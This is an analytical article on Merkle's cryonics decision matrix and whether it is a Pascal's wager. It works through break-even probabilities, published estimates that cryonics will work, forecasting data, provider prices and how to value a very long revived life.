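# Merkle's cryonics payoff matrix and the charge that it is a Pascal's wager

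## Merkle's tables and what they prove

Cryonics is the practice of preserving a legally dead person at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, about −196 °C, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Ralph Merkle, an American computer scientist and a director of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a cryonics organisation in Arizona, set out the choice to sign up as a two-by-two table. The word "Live" appears in only one of the four cells, in the row for people who sign up. Both supporters and critics have compared the argument to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century case for betting on God because the possible gain is infinite and the stake is finite. Merkle rejects the comparison.

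### Cryonics and information-theoretic death

The first person to be cryopreserved was James Bedford, a psychology professor who died in 1967. Richard Gibson tells his story in the Prindle Institute's *The Pascal's Wager of Cryopreservation*, where he reported that Alcor had roughly 190 people in storage and cited an estimate of 500 worldwide. Nobody has revived any of them, and Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, a magazine history of the field, concedes that nobody may ever do so. It says present techniques can preserve the information that makes a person who they are, if current neuroscience is right about where that information is stored. No existing technology can read that information back out.

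Merkle came to cryonics from cryptography. According to the National Inventors Hall of Fame's *Ralph Merkle*, he realised as a Berkeley undergraduate in 1974 that public-key cryptography was possible, and he later developed it with Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. Merkle (1994) draws on this background in *Cryonics, Cryptography, and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, where he treats the frozen brain as an enciphered message and asks whether a future analyst could recover the original. He does not expect thawing alone to revive patients, because thermal strain fractures the tissue and the chemicals that limit ice formation probably poison some of the enzymes. Revival would need tools able to move molecules one at a time and some record of where each molecule belongs.

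The whole argument therefore depends on the definition of death. *Information-Theoretic Death*, which builds on a definition Merkle published in 1992, defines a person as dead if damage has so disrupted the structures encoding memory and personality that nobody could recover them even in principle. Cremation does this, but cardiac arrest alone does not, at least for some hours. Merkle compares the person to a computer. One that has fallen from a seventh-floor window no longer runs, but the data are still on the disk, whereas one dissolved in acid is gone for good. Legal death is a different matter, since a court can declare a sailor dead while he is alive on a desert island, and doctors can pronounce death in a patient who has refused resuscitation when they could still have revived him.

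### The two tables

Merkle has drawn up the choice in two ways. The version in his web essay *Will Cryonics Work?* takes the form of a clinical trial. Researchers would cryopreserve the members of an experimental group as the need arose, give a control group conventional treatment, and count the survivors a century later. The essay calls the result an outcome matrix:

| | Cryonics works | Cryonics fails |
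|---|---|---|
| Experimental group | Live | Die |
| Control group | Die | Die |

"Works" here means that someone develops the means of revival and applies it before information-theoretic death occurs, whether from dementia, a botched preservation or an early thaw.

Merkle's general introduction to cryonics, also on the web, has a payoff matrix instead:

| | Cryonics works | Cryonics fails |
|---|---|---|
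| Sign up | Live | Die, lose life insurance |
| Do nothing | Die | Die |

Insurance is included because most members pay for their preservation with a life insurance policy, and the money goes to the cryonics organisation instead of their heirs.

The two tables differ by three words, and that difference changes what each one proves. In decision theory, one choice weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. In the outcome matrix, joining the experimental group weakly dominates joining the control group. If cryonics works, the experimental group lives and the control group dies. If it fails, everybody dies. The experimental group is therefore the better one to be in at any chance of success above zero, even one in a billion, and a person needs no more exact estimate of the odds to choose it.

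The conclusion follows so easily only because the outcome matrix leaves out cost. In the payoff matrix, which includes it, people who sign up and are unlucky die and lose the insurance money, while people who did nothing die without that loss. Signing up is better if cryonics works and worse if it doesn't, so neither choice dominates, and the table alone is not enough to show that doing nothing is a mistake.

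People nevertheless tend to repeat the argument as if cryonics cost nothing. Story (2022), in Alcor's magazine *Cryonics*, gives the usual wording: it might not work, but what do you have to lose? *Will Cryonics Work?* (Harris, 1989), an article in the same magazine that shares its title with Merkle's essay, answered this argument before either of Merkle's tables took its present form. Harris, a physician, reports that people sometimes defend cryonics as a rational gamble for atheists "no matter what the odds", since the chance of coming back without it is smaller still. He answers that this holds only if cryonics costs nothing, and that it in fact costs money and time, "which is to say that gambling on it costs a bit of your life".

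Merkle said much the same five years later. In the 1994 paper, he calls cryopreservation preferable to certain death if there is any chance of success, which is the dominance argument. In the next paragraph, he adds that there would be "no dilemma" if cryonics were free, but it is not, so each person must ask what it is worth. A critic who attributes to Merkle an argument that ignores cost therefore omits this qualification.

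### How the text changed

The 1994 paper is the earliest dated statement of the argument under Merkle's name, though he has since changed the web version. The essay with the outcome matrix cites Alzheimer's figures for 2011, so its present text dates from that year or later. The payoff matrix appears in Merkle's introduction, which exists in two versions. The older seems to date from about 2015, judging by its news items, and describes a hypothetical trial with results in 2115. The newer includes news from 2024 and moves the trial to 2125.

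The matrix is the same in both, and so are the questions that follow it. Merkle asks what value the reader places on a long and healthy life, what cryonics costs, what (presumably negative) value to put on being dead, and what chance of success to assume. These quantities would not matter if the table settled the choice by dominance.

In the older copy, Merkle ends the discussion by granting that different people will answer these questions differently and that the table provides a useful framework for thinking about them. The newer copy omits that sentence. Readers had already begun to treat the table as settling the question. A 2018 column in *Cryonics*, which appears online as Biostasis' *Cryonics Revival Scenarios*, names the argument "Merkle's Wager" and reports his conclusion that signing up is the favoured rational option. Merkle does believe that, and he puts the chance of success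 at 85% or more under favourable assumptions. But he bases his conclusion on his view of the odds and of the life on offer, because the table's four cells are also compatible with not signing up.

### The break-even probability

The usual way to combine the answers is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Let V be the value of revival, c the cost of signing up and p the chance that cryonics works, with V and c in the same unit. If dying without having signed up is given a value of zero, doing nothing has an expected value of zero, whatever p is.

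Suppose first that the member bears the cost either way, since the fees and the insurance money are gone whether or not revival comes. Signing up is then worth V − c with probability p, and −c with probability 1 − p:

p(V − c) + (1 − p)(−c) = pV − c

This is above zero when **p > c/V**.

Merkle's table has the cost only in the failure cell. Read literally, it makes signing up worth V with probability p and −c otherwise:

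pV − (1 − p)c = p(V + c) − c

This is above zero when **p > c/(V + c)**.

The threshold is always a little lower on the literal reading, because that reading doesn't count the price if the patient is revived. If "Live" already means the value of life minus the price, the two thresholds are equal, since replacing V with V − c turns c/(V + c) into c/V. The difference hardly matters when revival is worth many times its cost.

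Jeff Kaufman estimated the break-even probability in *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* (2011), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. He took the cost as about $300 a year. To find V, he imagined that revival was certain and estimated that he would then pay at most about $10,000 a year. The break-even probability is therefore 300/10,000, or 3%, which Kaufman gives as odds of 1:33. If the cost appeared only in the failure cell, it would be 300/10,300, or 2.9%.

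He had heard people at meetups put the chance at 1 in 2, while a friend whose opinion he respected guessed less than 1 in a million. On his valuation, the first figure would make membership worth $5,000 a year to him and the second less than a cent. His own estimate in the post was 1 in 567, which made membership worth about $18 a year to him, but it cost $300.

The method assumes that a one-in-33 chance of revival is worth one thirty-third as much as certain revival. This is true for someone who maximises expected value, but accepting Merkle's table doesn't commit anyone to doing that, and a person who dislikes long shots would want better odds than 3% before paying. The method also caps V at what the buyer can afford. Kaufman drew the $10,000 from the money he was willing to spend on himself, so no description of the far future could have raised it to $1 million.

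Harris avoided that ceiling by measuring everything in years of life. He supposed that a revived patient could expect 1,000 more years, compared with a normal lifespan of 75. At his most pessimistic estimate, a 0.23% chance of success, the gamble is worth 2.3 years, or 3% of a 75-year life. A member could therefore rationally devote about half an hour of every waking day to cryonics, which Harris thought a modest demand compared with stamp collecting. His calculation uses the same rule, p > c/V, rearranged as c < pV, and the result depends heavily on V. If the new life lasts 100 years instead of 1,000, the half hour falls to three minutes. Kaufman had also considered the prospect of millennia of excellent life, and thought it much less likely than revival alone.

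A third unit, the quality-adjusted life year, brings the dominance argument back. It weights each year of life by how good the person's health is. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, describes a calculation in this unit by the philosophers Francesca Minerva and Anders Sandberg. They consider cryothanasia, in which a dying patient chooses to end life early so as to be preserved in better condition. The patient gives up the remaining years for a chance at later ones, and the choice is rational if the ratio of remaining to potential years is less than the probability of success. Someone with half a good year left and 50 to gain would need a chance above 1%. In ordinary cryonics the patient is already legally dead and gives up no such years, so the threshold is zero and any chance of success is enough. But this result depends on the unit, which leaves out the premiums that members pay every year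 while they are alive.

Even a bet that clears the threshold by a wide margin is more likely to lose than win. The online essay *Cryonics Cost-Benefit Analysis* simulates a 20-year-old signing up with Alcor for preservation of the brain alone, and finds an average value of $18 million and a median of minus $100,000. Half of the simulated values were losses of $100,000 or worse, and some very large gains pulled up the average. The essay recommends signing up immediately. That is correct on expected value, given its inputs, but a reader who cares more about the typical result than the average could accept all of its inputs and still decline.

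### Gibson's scores

Gibson tried to get a verdict from the table without asking for a probability. He gave each cell a score and added up the rows:

| | Works | Does not work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for | Revived (+1) | Dead, money wasted (−0.5) | +0.5 |
| Wager against | Missed the chance at revival (−1) | Dead (0) | −1 |

The totals favour cryonics by a wide margin. There are two things wrong with them.

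Adding up a row gives its two cells equal weight, which assumes that cryonics has a 50% chance of working. But Gibson calls revival a "slim hope" in the same article. If p is the probability that cryonics works, his scores give signing up an expected value of 1.5p − 0.5 and not signing up an expected value of −p, so signing up is better only if p is above 20%. At 5%, the values are −0.425 and −0.05, and not signing up is clearly better.

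The other problem is the −1 given to people who don't sign up if the technology later works. Merkle's table rightly has "Die" in both cells of the bottom row, because a person who did nothing is just as dead whether or not the technology arrives. The difference between +1 and 0 already accounts for the revival they missed, so scoring it again at −1 counts one loss twice and doubles the advantage of signing up. Gibson modelled the numerical table on one that the philosopher Edward McClennen made for Pascal's wager, where −1 stands for misery after death, which is worse than the status quo. Cryonics has no such penalty for people who stay out. Correcting the −1 to 0 raises the threshold from 20% to 33%, which matches c/(V + c) for a cost of 0.5 and a revival worth 1.

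The −0.5 payoff is wrong in the other direction. It makes the wasted money half as bad as revival is good, and hardly anyone tempted by cryonics would agree. With Kaufman's ratio of 0.03, the threshold drops back to 2.9%.

### Whole bodies, brains and uploads

Advocates have since used the same kind of table to choose between forms of cryonics. Biostasis describes two such extensions, and both use the outcome matrix, with no entry for cost.

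*The Case for Whole-Body* (O'Neal and de Wolf, 2014) compares preserving the entire body with neuropreservation, which keeps only the brain, normally inside the head. If the brain holds everything that matters, both methods give complete survival. If it does not, whole-body patients still survive completely, but neuropatients survive incompletely. Whole-body preservation therefore dominates. But the comparison assumes optimal conditions for both methods and omits the higher price of keeping a body, which the article elsewhere leaves each reader to weigh. When the price is included, whole-body preservation is worth the extra money only if that amount is less than the following product: the probability that the brain alone is not enough, multiplied by the value of what a neuropatient would lose.

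There is also a technical objection that surgeons who work on the head alone can cool it faster and expose it to toxic chemicals for less time, so the neuropatient might have the better-preserved brain. O'Neal and de Wolf accept the point about cooling and exposure but reply that an organisation could treat the head separately and store the body as well. The dominance argument then holds for customers who can arrange and afford both.

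In *Brain Preservation and Personal Survival* (first published in 2017), Erler applies the reasoning to two methods of revival. The first repairs the original brain. The second preserves the brain with chemicals before cooling it, scans it in slices and runs the mind on a computer. If a person is identical with a particular physical brain, repair saves them but scanning kills them. If a person is a pattern of memories and character, both methods save them. If computers cannot be conscious, only repair restores a conscious person. Because repair is at least as good in every case, Erler calls traditional cryonics the safer bet while philosophers still disagree.

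His table assumes that technicians perform both procedures to the highest standard. When he wrote, that assumption left out the main argument for chemical fixation. Erler himself reports that there was better evidence that fixation preserved brain structure than that the cryonics procedure then in use did. That procedure shrank the brain to almost half its natural size, although one researcher had announced a way to avoid most of the shrinkage. Suppose that the ordinary cryonics procedure destroys the structures that hold memory and that fixation preserves them. Then, on the pattern view of identity, the uploaded patient survives and the cryonics patient does not, so neither method dominates. The choice again depends on how likely each of these possibilities is.

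## Estimates of the chance that cryonics works

Published estimates of the probability that cryonics works range from more than 85% to less than one in a thousand. Merkle's estimate of 85% or more is near the top. In *Will Cryonics Work?*, this estimate depends on three assumptions: the future is not dystopian, the patient is reasonably well preserved, and researchers develop molecular nanotechnology, the molecule-by-molecule repair tools needed for revival, and use it on patients.

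The main remaining risk is dementia, which can destroy memories before the patient dies. Merkle starts from a lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease of 17.2% for women and 9.1% for men. Alzheimer's accounts for 60% to 80% of dementia cases, so he puts the risk of any dementia at between a little over 10% and almost 30%. He assumes that half of these patients have lost the memories themselves and half have lost only access to them, a split he admits is arbitrary. This gives a risk of about 10% that dementia destroys a patient's memories.

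Merkle's 85% estimate assumes that his three conditions are met, but an expected-value calculation needs the overall probability, because members pay their fees whether or not civilisation survives. If the conditions have a one-in-four chance of all being met, and revival is impossible otherwise, the 85% becomes 21%. Merkle leaves out dystopian futures because their probabilities are difficult to estimate, and he concedes that good preservation is the assumption "most open to question", since relatives, medical staff and coroners have deliberately obstructed cryopreservations. Critics usually include these dangers in their estimates, so a critic who puts the chance at 20% may agree with Merkle about how much of a person survives in a well-preserved brain.

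### Multiplying the steps

The usual method is to multiply the probabilities of everything that must happen for cryonics to work. It comes from the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. The chemical engineer Dale Warren proposed a similar formula for cryonics, and Harris adapted it in 1989. He counted cryonics as a success if there is ever an ageless being who has at least half of the patient's memories and feels like the same person. He listed 13 conditions for this and gave each an optimistic and a pessimistic probability. His lowest figures were for the cryonics organisation avoiding internal collapse (20% to 60%) and for humanity not destroying the Earth and the patients with nanotechnology (20% to 50%). The product of all 13 is 0.23% using the pessimistic figures and 15% using the optimistic ones.

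Mike Perry, a computer scientist, replied in an appendix to the article. He largely agreed with Harris about six conditions that he regarded as technical, such as whether the preservation process keeps enough information. The other seven were social: for example, that cryonics stays legal, that revival becomes affordable and that society permits it. Perry objected that Harris had multiplied these as if they had nothing to do with one another. If many people took up cryonics, they would protect its legal status, keep its organisations honest and insist on reviving the patients, so all of these chances would rise together. He therefore estimated the social conditions as a single problem:

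| | Harris | Perry |
|---|---|---|
| Six technical conditions | 29–81% | 34–89% |
| Seven social conditions | 0.8–18% | 39–86% |
| All conditions | 0.23–15% | 13–77% |

Perry's social estimate depends on one event. He expected that researchers would soon learn to vitrify a brain reversibly, which means cooling it into a glass-like solid without ice crystals and bringing it back. That would prove that suspended life was possible and win people over. His formula for the chance of a good social outcome is

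s × [v × y + (1 − v) × z]

Here, s is the chance that a patient stays frozen for the next 20 years (75% to 95%), and v is the chance that researchers achieve reversible vitrification in that time (60% to 90%). The chance of a good outcome after those 20 years is y if they succeed (85% to 95%) and z if they fail (1% to 50%).

By 2009, when Perry's 20-year forecast period ended, nobody had reversibly vitrified a human brain, so v turned out to be 0. Alcor did keep its patients frozen, so s was 1 for them, which leaves only z. Perry's figures then give a social estimate of 1% to 50% and a total of 0.3% to 45%. The low end of that total is almost the same as Harris's estimate. Perry was right that the social conditions are connected, but most of his optimism came from the failed forecast.

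Shorter lists of steps have produced both high and low results. Roko (2009), in *Rationality, Cryonics and Pascal’s Wager*, a post on LessWrong, multiplied five chances and got 22.8%, which he called disappointing, though he doubted that anyone could be more optimistic. A commenter used the same five steps, added two more and got 3 in 2,048:

| Step | Roko | Commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation survives | 50% | 75% |
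| The patient is frozen quickly and well enough | 80% | 25% |
| Preservation keeps the necessary brain structure | 75% | 50% |
| The organisation keeps the patient safe | 80% | 25% |
| Someone revives the patient into a decent society | 95% | 25% |
| The technology for revival exists | not listed | 50% |
| The new life is long and good enough | not listed | 50% |
| Product | 22.8% | 0.15% |

Roko's result is about 156 times the commenter's. The commenter's two extra steps account for a factor of four, and the rest comes from different figures for the steps they share. Some of these figures can be checked. Another commenter cited Alcor as reporting that more than half of its cases were poor, which makes Roko's 80% chance of a quick and careful freezing look too high. Roko also left out dementia, and noted that including it at the 50% he thought possible would halve his total.

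### Splitting and correlation

Kaufman's list of possible failures is the longest. In *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?*, he multiplied the chances of avoiding each of 31 failures to get his estimate of 1 in 567. A reader objected that this was a strange kind of analysis because adding steps could only lower the result.

Splitting a step into smaller ones should not change the overall estimate. If a patient has an 80% chance of a good preservation, and someone divides this into arriving in time and carrying out the procedure correctly, the two new figures should still multiply to 80%. People seldom check this. They give each new step a figure that sounds reasonable by itself, and the product falls quickly. Harris pointed out that 13 steps at 95% each give 51%. Max More, a philosopher and former president of Alcor, also warns in *What is the probability of cryonics working?* that one could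 make almost any real event look unlikely by dividing it into enough parts. He miscalculates his own example, saying that 13 steps at 70% give 0.1% when the correct figure is about 1%.

There is also a bias in the other direction. More cites psychological research showing that people, including experts, usually overestimate the chance of an event that needs several things to go right. Listing the steps counters this bias, but it is hard to know when it overcorrects.

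Kaufman's list seems too pessimistic in one respect, because it includes four entries for "other" problems that he could not name. Together these reduce the chance of success by almost three quarters. Without them, his result would be 1 in 147. One of his readers regrouped the 31 failures into eight categories, set "other" to zero on the grounds that the list was complete, and used more hopeful figures for the rest. This gave a 29% chance of success, though zero is hard to defend for a process that may take a century.

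Another problem is treating correlated events as independent. Merkle describes someone who multiplies the chances that civilisation survives, that the cryonics organisation survives and that there is money for revival. If each has a 50% chance, the product is 12.5%. But an organisation can hardly survive without civilisation, and one that lasts for centuries probably has money. If the organisation has a 50% chance of surviving, and there is a 90% chance of money for revival if it does, the chance of all three is 45%.

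Kaufman's answer is that he never assumed independence. Each of his figures is the chance of a failure given that none of the earlier failures has happened. His 30% for the bankruptcy of a member's own cryonics company, for instance, applies only to futures in which society has not collapsed and some cryonics companies still exist. Multiplying conditional probabilities in this way is exact, however closely the steps are connected:

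P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This answers the mathematical objection, but estimating 31 conditional probabilities in a row is difficult in practice. If people forget to raise the later figures after assuming that the earlier steps went well, their product will be too low. Readers found places where Kaufman's list may have this fault. For example, one company's bankruptcy need not end its patients' chances of revival, because cryonics organisations have taken over each other's patients before.

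### Whether uncertainty should raise a low estimate

A reader commenting on Roko's post argued that the estimate of 3 in 2,048 should be higher simply because it was so uncertain. It could be too high by at most 3 in 2,048, since no probability is below zero, but it could be too low by much more. The economist Robin Hanson had put the chance above 5%. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is 5%, that possibility adds 0.5 percentage points to the average, more than three times the original estimate.

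The commenter agreed that the errors were lopsided but denied that this called for a correction. If two steps each have a true chance of either 10% or 40%, with both values equally likely, the average for each step is 25% and the product of the averages is 6.25%. The four equally likely combinations have products of 1%, 4%, 4% and 16%, which also average 6.25%. The true product can be further above the estimate than below it, but it is below more often, and the two effects cancel. In general, if the errors are independent, the mean of a product equals the product of the means.

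The proof requires each figure to be a mean over all the possibilities, whereas many people give the value they think most likely. It also requires the errors to be independent. If the two steps in the example are always both at 10% or both at 40%, the average product rises to 8.5%. Someone who is too pessimistic about technology will probably underestimate the chances of several steps at once, so there is a case for raising a very low estimate. Without this correlation between errors, having more room above the estimate than below it is not enough reason to raise it.

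### Choices that change the odds

More also has a deeper objection, to the method itself. He thinks that only one of Harris's 13 probabilities, the chance of reaching cryonicists before the brain has decayed too far, could be estimated by counting cases. The others concern unique future events, and many depend on what members and their organisations do. More quotes the cryonicist Thomas Donaldson: "Putting our fate into a model of passive probability assumes our own passivity." A member can, for example, keep the paperwork up to date and live near the facility, and an organisation can move its patients to another country if the law changes.

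Harris had already allowed for some of this. He noted that he could improve his odds by preparing his family and his estate, and that his figures applied to being frozen the next day, whereas he might have decades to improve the technology and the law. People can include such plans in a probability estimate, just as doctors give different odds to smokers and non-smokers. But no member can change whether the procedure destroys memory, and each has very little influence over whether civilisation lasts.

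When a reader urged Kaufman to raise his own chances by getting involved, he replied that he would rather spend the time playing music. He would have needed to make revival about 17 times as likely to reach his break-even chance of 3%. More concludes that nobody should take the numbers very seriously and that their main use is to show members what to work on. But people still have to decide whether to join, and the commenter with the low estimate asked a reader who distrusted all such figures why anyone would expect to decide better without them.

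### Whether a preserved brain keeps its memories

Kaufman went through his list with five members of a LessWrong group. They each settled on an answer before anyone spoke, and he varied the order of their answers so that nobody always followed the same person. Kaufman's *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012) gives the six results as 1 in 2, 1 in 5, 1 in 9, 1 in 23, 1 in 44 and, for Kaufman himself, 1 in 1,500. All six used the same steps and the same rule about conditional probabilities, so most of the spread must come from their different beliefs about the steps.

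Estimates differed most on the chance that the current process, even if perfectly performed, fails to preserve something necessary. The most hopeful person put it at 0% and Kaufman put it at 95%. He had become more pessimistic after reading a comment by a neuroscientist who specialised in synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. The neuroscientist wrote that much of the information about their strength disappears as soon as the synaptic membrane distorts. If Kaufman had used 0% instead, his overall estimate of the chance that cryonics works would have been 1 in 75.

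In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) report a survey of 312 neuroscientists on a closely related question. Of these, 33 specialised in the physical traces of memory and 279 had submitted work to a computational neuroscience conference. Participants imagined a brain successfully preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, a form of the chemical fixation that Erler discussed, and estimated the probability that it would retain enough information for someone, in theory, to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%.

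Decoding some memories is a much lower standard than reviving a person, so the researchers also asked whether such a brain could in theory be used to create a whole-brain emulation, a computer model that behaves just as the original did. The median estimate was 40%, rising to 62% if scientists had recorded the activity of that individual's brain cells beforehand. This question is more relevant to people who would accept an emulation as survival.

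Answers to the decoding question clustered around 10% and 75%, so few people held the middle view that the medians suggest. The memory specialists had a lower median than the conference group, 30% against 50%, but there were so few specialists that the difference could be due to chance. Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the conference group replied to the invitation, and Kendziorra works for a foundation that promotes biostasis, another name for this kind of preservation. However, the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts for preservation were over-represented.

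Roko put the chance of keeping the necessary brain structure at 75%. Replacing that with the survey's 40% lowers his total from 22.8% to 12%. Even 40% may be too high, because Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked about an ideal laboratory procedure, whereas many cryonics patients have spent hours without blood flow and are preserved by a different process.

Experiments give firmer support to another of Harris's conditions, that the brain holds a person's identity in its structure rather than in continuous electrical activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until brain activity stops, and *Structural brain preservation*, a review of the field, reports that this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. Harris's estimate of 95% to 99% for this condition looks reasonable.

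Direct evidence that memory survives cryopreservation comes from much simpler systems. The same review cites work on slices of rabbit hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories, and on the roundworm *C. elegans*. Worms that had learned a behaviour still showed it after researchers vitrified and revived them. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, one of whose authors ran the worm experiment, cautions that nobody has independently replicated it and that a worm has about 300 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain. The result shows that learning can survive vitrification, but it provides little evidence about whether the process works throughout an organ as large as the human brain, where the protective chemicals have much further to travel.

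### Organisations and forecasts

The survival of the cryonics organisation is one of the few steps with a historical record. The Cryonics Society of California froze its first patient in 1967 and had failed by 1979, when the bodies it stored had thawed. In 2013, a commenter on Kaufman's post added up the years for which that society and two other American organisations, Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, had stored patients, and counted one major failure in 85 organisation-years. If that rate were constant, an organisation would have a 31% chance of lasting a century. The commenter thought this far too pessimistic because the later organisations had learned from the disaster, and considered a 10% risk of failure reasonable.

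Users of the forecasting site Metaculus are more pessimistic. On the question *Will the Cryonics Institute go bankrupt before any … patients are revived?*, 41 forecasters put the chance at 83%. The remaining 17% would be the wrong figure for the organisation's chance of survival in an estimate that multiplies probabilities. If revival never becomes possible, the institute will presumably go bankrupt eventually, so the 83% includes futures in which the patients could not have been revived anyway. It also includes any in which another organisation rescues them.

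Forecasts of revival itself differ widely because forecasters were asked different questions. According to More, 436 Metaculus forecasters gave a person preserved today a 5.8% chance of waking up with their faculties and memories essentially complete, down from around 30% in 2021. ForkLeaf (2023) asked about the first success by anyone in *Will a cryonically frozen individual be resuscitated before 2100?*, and 259 forecasters put the chance at 6%. The figure is 50% for revival or emulation before 2200. A single success out of hundreds or thousands of patients would be enough, so this does not mean that a new member has an even chance.

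Individual estimates also differ widely from the averages. On Metaculus' *Before 1 January 2050, will any human cryonically preserved … be successfully revived?* (2018), the median forecast is 2% but the mean is 10%, because a minority give much higher figures. The forecasters won't find out for decades whether they were right, and they have little to lose by being wrong.

The forecasting question closest to a member's own is Metaculus' *What percentage of people cryopreserved between 2020 and 2050 will be revived* (2020), which sets a deadline of 2200. The 45 forecasters give a median of 1.4%, below Kaufman's break-even of 3%. But expected value depends on the mean, and the forecast is very lopsided, with a one-in-four chance that the share will be 13.5% or more. Together with the median and the lower quartile of 0.44%, this implies a mean of at least 3.8%. On these forecasts, a typical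 patient's chance of revival is therefore slightly above Kaufman's threshold, even though the most likely outcome is that almost nobody will be revived.

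## What signing up costs and what revival might be like

Whether a 4% chance of revival is worth paying for depends on the price and on how much a person values being revived. Kaufman's break-even of 3% is based on his own figures from 2011, but prices have changed since then and other people value revival very differently. Merkle's table also leaves out the possibility that a patient is revived and would prefer to have stayed dead.

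### Prices

Alcor charges its members every year and again at death. According to Alcor's *Membership Dues* (2022), the annual fee is $15 times the member's age on joining, so someone who joins at 30 pays $450 a year, and Alcor may raise the fee later. *The Total Cost of Biostasis*, a 2025 comparison of providers, gives the multiplier as $25, but its examples use $15.

Members must also arrange for Alcor to receive a minimum sum when they die. In 2022 the minimum was $80,000 for the brain alone and $200,000 for the whole body, according to Alcor's *Required Costs and Cryopreservation Funding Minimums*. By 2025 the whole-body minimum had risen to $220,000. Alcor asks for proof of funding every year and can change the minimum with 90 days' notice.

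The Cryonics Institute, in Michigan, looks much cheaper. *What Is the Cost of Cryonics?*, on the end-of-life care website SevenPonds, gives the institute's price as $1,250 for lifetime membership and $28,000 at death. Annual members pay a $75 joining fee, $120 a year and $35,000 at death. These prices don't include standby, a team that waits nearby and starts cooling the patient straight after legal death. A separate company sells that service for $48,000, plus $30,000 if the team carries out the procedure.

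| Provider, for someone joining at 30 | Fees while alive | Payment at death |
|---|---|---|
| Alcor, whole body | $450 a year | $220,000 |
| Alcor, brain only | $450 a year | $80,000 (2022) |
| Cryonics Institute, no standby | $1,250 once | $28,000 |
| Cryonics Institute, with standby | $1,250 once | $106,000 |

Alcor's prices include standby, so its brain-only option costs less than the Cryonics Institute's full service. A member who goes without standby saves money but risks hours of decay at room temperature, which lowers the chance of success.

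Alcor's dues of $450 a year are 50% more than Kaufman's total cost of $300 a year. US prices have risen by almost 50% since 2011, so, adjusted for inflation, the dues alone roughly equal the total on which he based his 3%, before any payment for insurance.

Insurance can also fall short. Alcor's *50th anniversary business model* gives the 1981 prices as $25,000 for a brain and $60,000 for a body, so a policy for either amount would have covered less than a third of the corresponding price in 2022. Cheap term insurance lasts only a fixed number of years, and the member may outlive it.

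### What else the money could do

Shaw (2009), in *Cryoethics*, gives the usual reply to complaints about the expense: "the money will be no good to me anyway once I'm dead". This is true of the lump sum, but members pay the dues and insurance premiums that secure it while they are alive. Someone who joins Alcor at 30 and dies at 80 will have paid $22,500 in dues, even if the rate never rises, plus the premiums.

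The reply comes closest to the truth at Sparks Brain Preservation, which doesn't practise cryonics in the usual sense. According to its *Services*, signing up is free, and preserving the brain with chemicals costs $45,000. A customer who leaves that sum in savings gives up only the chance to spend it in old age.

The heirs still lose the money. Shaw answers that if cryonics works, the parent's "death" was only an interruption, and children have no claim on a living parent's savings. He accepts that the spending would be selfish and wasteful if cryonics didn't work, but says it might. If the chance of success is 5%, though, a parent who leaves $80,000 to Alcor has a 95% chance of depriving the children for nothing. Shaw has a good case that this is no more selfish than paying for a risky operation, but the children's loss is still a cost, and its weight depends on how much the member cares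 about them. The same goes for money that would have gone to charity. Somebody with no heirs or causes in mind can leave both out.

According to Alcor's *FAQ*, many members have also wanted for decades to keep some assets for their life after revival, and Alcor offers a model trust for this purpose. The price of cryonics therefore belongs in both cells of Merkle's top row, since a revived patient would have had a use for the money too.

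A commenter on Timwi's 2011 LessWrong post *Cryonics and Pascal’s wager* suggested that the money spent on cryonics might do more for other kinds of life extension. Another replied that none of them works yet, and that experiments on preserving brains give results much sooner than attempts to extend life to 150. That is a good reason to fund preservation research, but a membership funds little of it. Of Alcor's $200,000 minimum in 2022, $60,000 paid for the procedure, $25,000 went to the standby fund and $115,000 to long-term care.

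Other drawbacks are harder to value in dollars. *Cryonics Cost-Benefit Analysis*, by a blogger who writes as niplav, mentions tens of hours of reading, tens more of paperwork, the embarrassment of seeming weird, and conflict with relatives, but leaves them all out of the calculation as too small or too hard to measure. The hours are small beside $80,000, but a lasting quarrel with a spouse may not be. Harris thought some of the time was a benefit, because the fight against death makes a satisfying life's work even if it fails. That applies to people who work on cryonics, but hardly at all to those who only sign up.

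### The value of a very long life

Harris thought a 0.23% chance of 1,000 more years was worth half an hour a day. In *Will Cryonics Work?*, he says this assumes only that the goal is to maximise years of life. That is a large assumption, because it means that every year counts equally, whether it is the first after revival or the thousandth, and that a small chance of many years can be as good as the certainty of a few. By the same rule, a patient with two good years left should give them up for a 0.23% chance of 1,000, because 0.23% of 1,000 is 2.3.

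The half hour falls to three minutes for someone who cares less about distant years and discounts each life at 2% a year from its start. At that rate, 1,000 years are worth about 50 undiscounted years, and 75 years are worth about 39.

niplav also counts every year equally, citing the philosopher Hilary Greaves. She argues that health planners should not discount future health for its own sake, although they may do so to allow for uncertainty or for the further benefits that early health brings. This is an argument about how to value health, and a person deciding whether to pay may still feel less concern for a stranger-like self in the year 3000.

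niplav's main model multiplies single estimates. There is a 90% chance that preservation takes place and a 5% chance of revival, followed by 4,260 years worth $50,000 each. The product is $9.6 million. After niplav allows for poor preservation, human extinction, the arrival of anti-ageing medicine and the costs, signing up at 20 is worth about $850,000.

niplav then tries the figures a critic might choose: a 60% chance of preservation, a 1% chance of revival and 50 more years. The product is now $15,000, against $90,000 for the preservation alone, and signing up loses money at every age. The critic's product is 639 times smaller, and the shorter life accounts for a factor of 85.

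The simulation uses ranges instead of single estimates, and it gives a mean gain of $18 million but a median loss of $100,000. A few very large gains can pull the mean far above the median. For example, if 97 people out of 100 each lost $100,000 and the other three each gained $603 million, the mean would be a gain of about $18 million and the median a loss of $100,000. The typical loss in the simulation, niplav thinks, comes from cases in which anti-ageing medicine arrives before the customer dies, so the fees buy nothing.

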